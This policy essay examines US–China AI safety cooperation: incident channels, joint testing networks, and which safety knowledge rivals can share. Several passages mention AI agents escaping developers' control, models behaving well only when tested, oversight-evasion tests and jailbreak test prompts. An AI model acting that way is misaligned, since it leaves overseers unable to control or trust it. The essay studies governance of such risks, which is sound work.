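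The rivalry continued throughout this period. On 8 September three US agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese firms of copying American models through distillation and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing called this groundless. Twelve days later the two sides held their first AI dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. Bessent told an audience in New York that month that the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

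This sequence is the strongest evidence that treating AI as a security matter can open channels as well as close them. The Trump administration had shown little interest in AI safety as a scientific subject, but it acted once a model looked like a weapon that a third party could steal. Whether channels open or close depends on whether officials see the danger as coming from China or from hackers and escaped AI agents. American officials now see it as coming from both, so they want to warn Chinese officials about accidents while denying Chinese companies the best chips.

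The opening is narrow, however, as the agreements of 2026 left Proclamation 10043, the Chinese travel controls and the Entity List in place. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University welcomed talks on cyberattacks and loss of control, but warned in May that AI security should not become an excuse for securitizing open models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers. She also said China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone.

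### The one research item on the agenda

Most of what the two governments have described since May is crisis management or military restraint, except for pre-release testing. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. This would be safety research exchange in the full sense, because laboratories could use what they learned to find faults they had missed.

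However, he was describing an expectation, and China's public summary of the dialogue does not mention this work. The people who know the practices would also have to be there, because a Treasury official can agree that testers should meet but cannot explain why a model scored too low. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but thinks even this could fail because of distrust. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has proposed technical exchanges on evaluation and joint or parallel exercises. In a parallel exercise, each country could work through the same imagined accident separately, which may be easier to arrange because neither government would have to open its models to the other.

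### The network of testing bodies

Government testing bodies already do this kind of work together, but without China. Ten governments and the European Union agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of that agreement and held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

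For that meeting, American, British and Singaporean testers ran a pilot test on Llama 3.1, an openly available model from the American company Meta. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in different languages and its tendency to invent facts that were not in a document it was given. Because they all tested the same model, different results pointed to differences in prompts, settings or scoring.

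Singapore led the second exercise, which took place in early 2025 and covered ten languages. Participants tested two open models with more than 6,000 translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI model both judged the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI judge's reliability also varied. A developer who tests only in English could therefore miss a weakness that users in Malaysia or Kenya would find. The ten languages included Mandarin and Cantonese, but the published report named no mainland Chinese institution among the participants.

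In July 2025 a third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led tests of whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and Britain led tests of their hacking ability. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, because the methods were still new. Travel and export rules make it difficult for Americans and Chinese to share practical testing skills in a similar way.

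The United States has been a less consistent member than its founding role suggests. It is not among the nine participants named in the reports on the second and third exercises. Reuters reported that the American delegation to the Paris summit in February 2025 did not include staff of the US AI Safety Institute. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, as the American and British institutes had already done, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes the testing fairly well and may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. It also shifts the emphasis from the purpose of the tests to their technique.

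Securitization may have reduced American participation in this network, but it is not the only possible cause. The administration also disliked safety regulation that it considered burdensome, at home and in Europe, for reasons that had little to do with China.

### China's place outside and CnAISDA

Geopolitechs reports that the United States did not invite China to the San Francisco meeting, held a few months after the disappointing talks in Geneva. The network could reasonably have excluded China for having no equivalent institute at the time, but it included Kenya and Australia, which had none either. The choice seems to have been at least partly political, although the members may also have wanted to build trust among a small group before admitting a rival.

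Several institutions launched a Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. It is a network of existing bodies rather than a new government laboratory. It gives foreign testers someone to contact, and its members include laboratories that could run a test.

But CnAISDA, like CAISI, is not a regulator. If testers at both bodies agreed that a model was dangerous, each body would still have to persuade another part of its government to act. American rules also complicate technical work, because the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose researchers helped launch CnAISDA, is on the Entity List.

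China has also begun to build its own institutions. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes it as an offer to developing countries to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese analysts fear an arrangement between China and the United States would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries. The same concern might make Beijing prefer a larger testing network to a private exchange with CAISI, provided that it had a say in the rules.

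### The International AI Safety Report

The United States and China have both taken part in the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio leads the independent experts who write it, and Britain provides the secretariat. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts but cannot dictate the text. Both countries had representatives on the panel for the first full edition, in January 2025. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, were among that edition's senior advisers.

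China again had an adviser for the second edition, in February 2026, but the United States declined to support it. Bengio told TIME that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then chose not to put their government's name to the final version.

The report is a limited form of research exchange because it reviews evidence that is mostly public already. It is useful to officials because Americans and Chinese can start from the same account of what models can do and how uncertain the evidence is. American researchers can still download and cite the second edition, but American negotiators who rely on it in the new dialogue will be quoting a document that their government chose not to endorse.

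## What safety knowledge rivals can share and what it gives away

If American and Chinese officials exchange testing practices, as Bessent expects, Chinese developers may find dangers in their models that they would otherwise have missed. They may also learn how to make those models more capable, because testers have to find prompts that bring out a model's full ability, and developers can use the same prompts to improve their products. Safety knowledge ranges from methods with almost no such second use to methods that are nearly the same as ordinary product engineering.

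Sharing can also reveal how capable the sender's models are, even if nobody explains a technique. IAPS gives the example of a company that has started red teaming its model (attacking it to find weaknesses) for a particular dangerous ability. Listeners may conclude that the model has that ability or soon will. They may draw the same conclusion, rightly or wrongly, if a company suddenly tightens its safety measures.

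### Four ways that joint safety work can backfire

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, listed four risks of doing safety research with a rival:

- The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, which a country would regret if it had wanted the new abilities for itself.
- It might help the rival more than the sender, so that a leading country loses part of its lead.
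- It might expose secrets on other subjects. A joint study of whether AI could attack a power grid, for example, might require details of the grid.
- It might let a hostile partner do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The 22 authors then judged how far each risk applies to four areas of research. They concluded that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluation methods, but they did not advise against cooperating on the latter two.

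These rankings are reasoned judgements, not measurements. The authors deliberately left out the benefits of cooperating in each area, so an area could rank as easy but bring little benefit. None of them lists an affiliation with a Chinese institution, and a Chinese laboratory might rank the areas differently. Verification ranks as "easy" and includes inspections of data centres, but a government that fears American intelligence collection may be least willing to allow those inspections.

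### From incident reports to interpretability

Incident reports can be useful without revealing much technical knowledge. If a developer reports that an agent escaped from a test because someone had misconfigured a server, foreign teams can check their own servers without learning how the developer trained the agent. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries first agree on what counts as an incident and who should receive which details. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep secret.

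An incident report can still reveal a model's capabilities to rivals, such as the ability to break into a company's network. This matters less once the incident is public. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank, proposed that US officials give their Chinese counterparts a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and let them ask questions. It was already public knowledge that OpenAI's agents could carry out such a break-in, so the useful part of the briefing would be how OpenAI lost control of them.

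The United States could also learn from China about incident reporting. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing how to design a reporting system.

**Testing protocols** set out procedures, such as which tests a developer should run before releasing a model and which results should stop the release. They mostly contain what both sides already know, so Bucknall and colleagues see little risk that sharing them would make a rival's models more capable. They worry more about politics, because governments and companies use standard-setting to favour their own products. Because the content is already familiar, sharing it may also bring little benefit. A Chinese developer that already does red teaming learns little from a document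 that recommends it.

Standards for protecting model weights are a partial exception. Both countries want to keep weights away from criminals, and they could agree on how an outsider might check a laboratory's security. But the more a laboratory reveals about its own defences, the more it helps thieves, including those working for the other government.

Verification methods let one side check the other's claims. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish verification from investigation, which means trying to discover what data a developer used to train a model. A verifier instead tests the developer's statement that it used a particular dataset. Other methods would check how much computing power a training run used, for example by counting chip-hours. Such checks would matter if governments ever agreed on a limit, and the tools for them do nothing to improve a model.

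An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also see how it is secured. A partner who helps write the checking software could hide a flaw in it that later lets them fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each knew in advance how much the other could see. AI has few comparable tools yet. In 2025, research on checking computing use was at an early stage, and methods for proving mathematically that a system meets its specification did not work for language models or complex agents.

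**Dangerous-capability tests** could prevent more harm, but sharing them also gives away more. A developer that never checks whether its model can help make a virus may release one that can without knowing it. However, RAND notes that someone could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Even without seeing the questions, a developer could use a reliable score to learn whether its attempts to build a dangerous model are working.

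Techniques for drawing out a model's full ability are especially easy to reuse. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. If an evaluator discovers a similar technique, sharing it with a rival's testers also gives it to the rival's engineers.

Some parts of evaluation are safer to share. Tests for false or biased answers require no military secrets. Research on why tests go wrong doesn't either, for example when a model has memorised the answers because the questions leaked into its training data. IAPS also considers it fairly safe to share technical details of tests for abilities that would help an AI system evade oversight. Presumably neither government wants a model that can escape its developer's control.

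**Alignment training methods** are harder to separate from capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model less likely to produce harmful answers, but it also makes the model better at following instructions, and so more useful to an army or a hacker. RAND adds that developers can use it to instil Communist Party ideology as easily as liberal values. IAPS suggests concentrating on work with fewer side benefits, such as methods that stop a model from seeking power or that detect unusual behaviour. Another example is research on how AI systems interact, which addresses accidents like the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms set each other off.

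The Center for American Progress would go much further. It wants both countries to publish their latest research on alignment and on keeping control of models. It thinks the United States might gain from publishing even if China did not, because Americans would be safer if Chinese models were better aligned, and Chinese developers might build the methods into the open models that people download worldwide. It also argues that better alignment gives no lasting competitive advantage. That is doubtful for a method like training on human feedback, since people prefer a model that does what they ask. The argument is stronger for control methods, such as software that watches an agent and stops it when it leaves its assigned task, because they do not make the model more capable.

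**Interpretability** research studies how a model's internal computations produce its answers. It might show that a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested. Researchers can do much of this work on open models, so publishing it need not reveal anything about a company's secret models. But according to RAND, interpretability discoveries have in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which are most valuable to developers who cannot buy the best chips. IAPS cites work that helped models handle longer texts. Such side effects are hard to predict, so an official reviewing papers before publication would probably approve the few that had them.

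### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Knowledge that is safe to share is of little use if the other side doesn't want it. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines which subjects concern both countries. The team collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Researchers read them in the original languages and marked 430 passages by the risk or governance method they addressed. Two authors then separately graded how far the two countries agreed on each subject and resolved differences between their grades by discussion.

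| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; lack of robustness; lack of interpretability | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
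| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; liability; controls on data and computing power; pilot schemes |

The word "moderate" can hide large differences. A benchmark from a Chinese state think tank tested what a model would say, and listed hazardous chemicals under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order dealt with how much more a model would help someone build a weapon than the internet alone would. China's 2025 safety framework has since moved closer to the American approach by covering nuclear, biological and chemical misuse.

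Siddiqui and colleagues propose different forums for different subjects. They want governments to discuss tests for AI abilities that affect national security, and how to keep advanced models away from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would handle the reliability of commercial products, and an industry group would work on labelling AI-generated content. Track II groups would take up newer ideas, such as using AI to test other AI systems.

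Much of the American half of the study is out of date. Federal agencies and the White House supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump has rescinded. The study also warns that common ground does not show where talks would be most valuable.

Saad Siddiqui helped lead both 2025 papers, which seem to conflict. One recommends that governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities, and the other ranks evaluation among the harder areas for cooperation. But governments could agree on which capabilities to test for and which results are unacceptable without sharing their test questions or prompting techniques. There also seems to be some demand for such talks. In Kimmel's small survey, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse was among the leading topics when he combined value with feasibility.

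### A rule for deciding what to share

A simple rule helps to show why officials who agree about the facts can disagree about sharing. A country gains from sharing a piece of safety knowledge when

rL + b > gv

Here r is the reduction in the chance that a disaster abroad reaches the sender, L is the loss from such a disaster, and b is the value of what the sender learns in return. The rival gains capability g, and each unit of that gain harms the sender by v.

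Suppose a government is deciding whether to share an incident-reporting protocol and a new training method. The numbers are invented, and L is 1,000 in both cases.

| | Reporting protocol | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided (rL) | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 | 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 |
| Learned in return (b) | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Total benefit** | **1.5** | **2** |
| Cost if v = 1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
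| Cost if v = 20 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 3 × 20 = 60 |

The training method prevents more harm than the protocol does, but sharing it gives the rival 30 times as much capability. Sharing the method is a mistake even at v = 1. The protocol is clearly worth sharing at v = 1 but not at v = 20, because its break-even point is v = 1.5 ÷ 0.1 = 15.

Race framing raises v by making a rival's progress look more dangerous. An official who sees AI as one industry among many will expect a better Chinese model to cost American companies some sales, while one who believes that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the others will see the same model as a threat to national survival. For example, *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to American national security. A reader who is persuaded by it may move from v = 1 to v = 20 and refuse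 to share the protocol, even though neither the protocol nor the danger it addresses has changed.

A high v may be justified. If a small lead decides who dominates the next century, officials should guard it closely. But the same belief should also raise r, because a rival that races is more likely to have an accident, so the safety knowledge may prevent more harm.

Raising v matters most for knowledge that gives the rival a lot. Telling a rival only that "this attack was an accident" gives it almost nothing (g is close to zero), so that message can be shared at almost any v. This helps explain why Washington and Beijing could agree on an incident channel in 2026 while still restricting each other's researchers.

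Officials should measure both r and g against what would happen if they shared nothing. If Chinese researchers would discover the training method themselves in six months, sharing it gives China a six-month gain and brings only six months of extra safety. RAND accepts that China's skilled researchers will probably find most American secrets eventually, but argues that even a few months could be valuable if AI progress speeds up.

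The rule depends on r, which nobody knows precisely and which could even be negative. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage a driver to go faster. A Chinese general who trusts a model because of its American safeguards might give it control of a weapon it still cannot handle. The rule also has no separate term for what the sender reveals about itself, so anyone using it would have to count an exposed weakness as a further harm.

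A sender may also get something more valuable than knowledge in return. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) summarises a model by Stafford and Trager in which the leader in a technology race shares some technology with a laggard, and the laggard drops out. The bargain fails if the two are too close in the race, as the United States and China may already be.

### Warnings that speed up a rival

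A warning about a dangerous ability can lead a rival to work harder even if it contains no technical details, because the rival may realise that it is behind. Haotian Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) examines this problem using a mathematical model of two competing laboratories. One laboratory finds evidence of a danger and can publish it so that others can repair vulnerable software. More advanced laboratories are more likely to make such discoveries, so a warning also hints at progress. The rival then either keeps to its schedule or speeds up, and speeding up makes an accident that would hurt both laboratories more likely.

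A laboratory with a valuable lead has the most to lose if its rival speeds up, so it is less likely to share warnings. The rival knows this, so it infers less progress from a voluntary warning than it would from a randomly chosen test result. Under many conditions, the rival speeds up after some warnings and ignores others.

Suppose a government then pays laboratories to report dangers, doubling what they gain from each report. As long as the rival still ignores some warnings, the number of warnings doubles and each one is twice as likely to make the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. But the mix of laboratories that issue warnings stays the same, so an official who looked only at the published reports would see more true warnings and no sign of a faster race.

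According to Haotian Ding's results, if a laboratory's only reward for reporting is a lower risk of a shared accident, its voluntary warnings reduce that risk overall, even after counting the rival's response. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can also make the rival less likely to respond to each public one. The American–Chinese incident channel cannot help in this way because the rival receives its warnings.

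The model is about companies, and the warnings in it confirm a danger but reveal nothing else about performance. Real announcements often reveal more. Anthropic, for example, published test results along with its warning about Mythos. But rivals sometimes react to very little information. Haotian Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that others had made a breakthrough.

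Researchers also disagree about whether it is dangerous for competitors to know each other's progress. IAPS compares two models of technology races. More disclosure makes the race more dangerous in the older model, but in the more recent one it does so only if a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning. Officials who believe a small lead matters that much in AI therefore have a reason to hide their progress, but the models do not establish whether that belief is correct.

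### How the United States shared nuclear locks

The best historical evidence comes from permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University and a co-author of the Siddiqui study, examined this and later cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Bucknall and colleagues draw on his work to explain why the designs could be shared: both countries clearly benefited from preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets.

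The Berlin and Cuban missile crises took place in the same years, so v can hardly have been low. Sharing still made sense because g was close to zero and L was enormous. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, and an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. Intense rivalry therefore does not rule out sharing knowledge when g is low and L is high.

The United States did not repeat this with China or Pakistan, even though RAND thinks that circumstances tended to favour sharing. RAND attributes this partly to a lack of earlier contact between experts. Strangers can share simple ideas, but sharing a more complicated device takes long conversations between specialists who know and trust each other. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which might have increased the overall danger.

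Few AI safety methods are as easy to separate from the dangerous technology as an early PAL was. A rule that a second person must approve an agent's access to the internet comes close, since anyone can explain it in a minute and it does not improve the agent. Training with human feedback is much harder to separate because it changes the model itself. The Soviet case therefore supports sharing procedures and simple safeguards much more than sharing training methods.

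It is less clear what China does with foreign knowledge in civil nuclear power. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that China built its nuclear industry in considerable part on foreign technology, and that officials put growth ahead of safety while regulators fell behind. Jeffrey Ding, by contrast, told Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, that China had achieved "a remarkable safety record" in nuclear power and civil aviation.

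Both could be partly right. An industry can use foreign knowledge to become both safer and more competitive, which is why the rule counts r and g separately. A good safety record is also weaker evidence for reactors than for airlines, because serious nuclear accidents are so rare that a badly run industry could go decades without one.

### Designs for limited exchange

To limit these risks, RAND proposes avoiding technical subjects and discussing risk management, red lines and incident reporting instead. This would protect American secrets fairly well, but it would also exclude most of what engineers need to make a model safer. Other proposals try to allow some exchange of technical knowledge.

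The usual approach is to divide subjects by sensitivity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two governments share limited information about emerging threats and the best ways to detect dangerous abilities, and leave less sensitive subjects to Track II groups. This division makes sense for threats, because officials can share classified warnings that professors cannot. It works less well for testing methods, because many of the people who understand them work for companies.

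Brookings proposes "parallel" exchange, an idea it takes from Matt Sheehan of Carnegie. Each side would explain how it tests and protects its models because it wants the other to do this well. Neither would demand anything in return, so neither would have a promise to enforce or a reason to accuse the other of cheating. The exchange would exclude access to American models and the dispute over chips. However, it cannot produce restraint that a country would not choose for itself.

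Chinese state television has also called for talks to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, according to the Center for American Progress. That distinction is easy enough to draw for a stolen bioweapon recipe, but much harder for a method that makes a model both safer and more useful. A government could label such a method as either one to suit its own interests.

More ambitious plans go in stages. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the two countries first set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange information about what their systems can do, and warn each other before very large training runs, and later invest in shared research infrastructure. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable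 their unreleased systems are. IAPS wants unofficial participants to keep this information secret. A government can reasonably choose to share it when its professors cannot, because the government can weigh the risk and insist that the other side reveal as much. But this kind of sharing would be among the first to fail if v rose.

A third country can host technical work that would be awkward in Beijing or Washington. Singapore has made a start with its scientific conferences. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which came out of them, cites Bucknall and colleagues and names certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as good subjects for cooperation. A neutral host can keep the agenda on science, but it doesn't remove the need for an export licence or reduce the advantage a rival gains from learning a technique.

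A country can also let another test its model without handing the model over. Black-box testing protects the developer's files, but the developer may see the tester's questions, and the tester learns what the model can do. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations of secure environments that keep the test data private. In a full version, the developer would load its model into a sealed system and the foreign tester would load its questions. Neither could read what the other had put in, and only an agreed result would come out. A pass or fail would reveal less about the model than a detailed score. Both sides would still have to trust the hardware, which is difficult when one of them designed the chips.

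A jointly run computing cluster would allow deeper research. Bucknall and colleagues cite the CERN physics laboratory and the International Space Station as precedents, and think a partner's progress would be easier to notice on a shared machine. But a partner could misuse the cluster, and Chinese researchers might gain access to computing power that American chip controls are meant to deny them.

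The least risky place to start may be an open Chinese model, whose weights American testers can already download. Each side could run the same harmless test, such as measuring how often the model invents facts, and discuss why their scores differed. This would give neither side a model it did not already have, and it would reveal nothing about secret American models. If the American team scored higher because it knew a better way to prompt the model, it could then decide whether to share that method.

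## How lost contact affects judgments of a rival's intentions

American officials deciding what to share with China have to judge how much harm a more capable Chinese model would do, and that depends partly on what Chinese leaders want. A government that seeks dominance might train much the same models as one that would accept limits on dangerous AI if Washington accepted them too. Contact between researchers and officials is one way to tell the two apart. If restrictions reduce contact, American officials have less evidence about China's intentions when they decide whether to add more restrictions.

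### From less contact to more restrictions

Suppose the United States stops its testers from working with a Chinese laboratory. American officials can still read the laboratory's papers and estimate how many chips it has. But they no longer hear which dangers its staff worry about, or whether managers delay a release after a bad test result. Officials usually get more blame for missing a threat than for exaggerating one, so they assume the worst and tighten visa or export rules. Chinese officials know just as little about American plans. They take the new rules as a sign of hostility and keep more of their researchers at home, which leaves both governments with even less information.

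A rival's capabilities and intentions are especially hard to judge in AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments can reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, adds that intentions are also hard to verify because the technology is opaque and changes quickly. She thinks the two countries agree on many of the dangers, including loss of control over military AI. But each judges a proposal for cooperation first by whether it would help the other, because neither trusts the other to show restraint.

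The weakest part of this account is the claim that less contact leads to worst-case estimates. Americans overestimated Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, but they have also underestimated China's progress in AI. According to American Affairs, a policy journal, too many American observers believed before DeepSeek's success in January 2025 that China could not make AI breakthroughs on its own, although the available evidence suggested otherwise. Lost contact makes estimates less accurate, and whether they become too fearful or too relaxed depends on what officials already believe. Complacency may also turn into alarm, as it did when DeepSeek's release surprised many policymakers and they called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

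Xiao reports in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that many Chinese and American experts she has met share similar concerns about where AI is heading. An American who hears these concerns from Chinese scientists learns much more about what those scientists think than about what Xi Jinping would agree to.

### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence should change a belief. Suppose an American official sees a 30% chance that China would accept restraint, meaning that it would agree to limits on dangerous AI work and keep to them if the United States did the same. The official watches for a cooperative act that requires some sacrifice, such as reporting an embarrassing accident or letting foreign testers examine a model before release. In a given year, the probability of such an act is 0.6 if China would accept restraint and 0.2 if it would not.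 These numbers are invented.

If the official sees a costly act, the new belief is

P(would accept | act) = (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 56%

If the channel is open and the year passes without one, the official uses the probabilities of silence, 0.4 and 0.8:

P(would accept | silence) = (0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.12 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 18%

If the channel is closed, the official will see nothing regardless of what China wants. The silence is therefore not evidence about China's intentions, and the official's belief should stay at 30%.

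| What the official sees | Probability if China would accept restraint | Probability if it would not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A costly act | 0.6 | 0.2 | 56% |
| Silence, channel open | 0.4 | 0.8 | 18% |
| Silence, channel closed | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| An act that a racing China can imitate | 0.6 | 0.5 | 34% |

An official who mistakes the closed channel for an open one will read the silence as refusal and lower their belief to 18%. After three such years, the belief falls to about 5%, although no evidence has arrived. Even a genuine costly act in the fourth year would raise it only to 14%. At each stage, the low estimate seems to justify keeping the channel closed.

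The official who closed the channel would probably not make this mistake, but a successor might. The successor may find years of files with no record of Chinese cooperation, and not know that visa refusals had stopped the meetings where it might have happened. Partial restrictions are also harder to allow for than a complete break. If they prevent half of all costly acts, an official who sees none should lower the belief to 25%, but one who does not realise how much the restrictions prevent will lower it to 18%.

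Chinese silence may also reflect distrust. Xiao argues that Western security officials tend to think rules and transparency can build trust gradually, while their Chinese counterparts more often see trust as a precondition for cooperation. This is a broad generalisation, and China did agree to an incident channel in 2026 while relations were poor. But if she is right, a China that would accept restraint might still hold back for now. If the probability that such a China takes a costly act is 0.3 rather than 0.6, silence on an open channel reduces the belief that China would accept restraint only to 27%.

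Closing the channel takes away a careful official's chance to find out more about the rival's intentions, but it does not make that official more pessimistic on average. With an open channel, the official's belief has a 32% chance of rising to 56% and a 68% chance of falling to 18%, which averages out at the same 30% as with the channel closed. The loop therefore depends on officials who misread silence, or who plan for the worst case whatever they believe.

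### When a rival can imitate cooperation

Even if China were racing, it might cooperate for show, hoping that American developers would slow down. If it would do so with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2, a cooperative act would raise the official's belief that China is not racing only from 30% to 34%.

Some cooperative acts are easier to fake than others. Any government can sign a declaration, but a government that lets foreign testers question its engineers risks revealing that its safety team has no staff or no say over releases. People who work together can ask follow-up questions, so restricting contact can both reduce the number of cooperative acts and make the remaining ones easier to fake.

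Rendall and colleagues suggest that sharing solutions to the alignment problem would signal cooperative intentions. They also argue that every state has an incentive to share them, because no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. The second claim weakens the first, because it implies that even a racing country would share its alignment methods out of self-interest. Sharing them could still make everyone safer, but it would reveal little about whether a country is racing.

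An accident report through the new incident channel would be better evidence, because it would embarrass the government that made it. But silence on that channel will be hard to interpret, because China could be hiding accidents or could have had none to report.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues argued that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that it was not obviously talking or acting in public as if it wanted to get there first. They also noted that AI development lacked the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, a point two of the three had already made in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

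The argument from secrecy is weaker than it was in 2025. The US government has since classified its main test of AI hacking ability, and China reportedly makes some AI researchers ask permission to travel. These measures are still far from the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, but they move towards it. The argument from public behaviour is also limited, because a government that wanted to race secretly would try to look as if it were not racing.

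Spending and business strategy are harder to disguise. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for a single year. Chinese developers also want excellent models, but they compete more on efficiency, adoption, and putting AI into machines such as robots. Chan said much the same in written testimony to a House committee. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts a Chinese strategy built around long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

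But Chan attributes China's priorities partly to a shortage of computing power and capital. A company that cannot buy enough advanced chips will work on efficiency whether or not it wants to reach superintelligence first. American chip controls therefore make this evidence harder to interpret, much as a closed channel makes silence uninformative. If the controls ended and Chinese firms still chose cheap, widely used products over enormous training runs, Americans would learn far more about their aims.

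The case that China wants AGI has become stronger. Its 2017 AI plan used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either general-purpose AI or AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* accepts that the more modest reading was a safe one at the time. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 uses the term again and distinguishes it from general-purpose large models. ChinaTalk concludes that it is increasingly hard to believe Beijing sees AI only as an engine of economic growth.

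Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes a division of labour in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are expected to apply breakthroughs on a large scale. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Brookings regards him and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI, but they run two of China's most important AI developers.

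Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for different aims. The Five-Year Plan and Wu's remarks are good evidence that influential people in China want AGI, but weaker evidence that the leadership thinks the first country to build it will dominate the rest. A government that only wants AGI can wait a few years for a safer system, but one that expects the first builder to dominate may feel that it cannot. Wu also has shareholders and engineers to impress, so Xi does not necessarily share his ambitions.

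Whether China is racing is also a separate question from whether it would accept restraint. A country might race because it expects its rival to race, and gladly stop if both stopped together. Another might have no interest in superintelligence and still refuse to let foreigners inspect its data centres. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. If the argument is right, even proof that China is racing would not show that it would reject a deal. This paper and the one by Rendall and colleagues are not fully independent, because Leonard Dung contributed to both.

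### What Xi and Trump said in November 2026

At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that China and the United States should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Foreign minister Wang Yi had gone further in October, calling for the two countries to discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts …*, 2026).

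In a speech to Asia-Pacific leaders on the same day, Trump said that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then promised to oppose regulation, but reports differ on which kind. IANS, in *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, report that he opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI.

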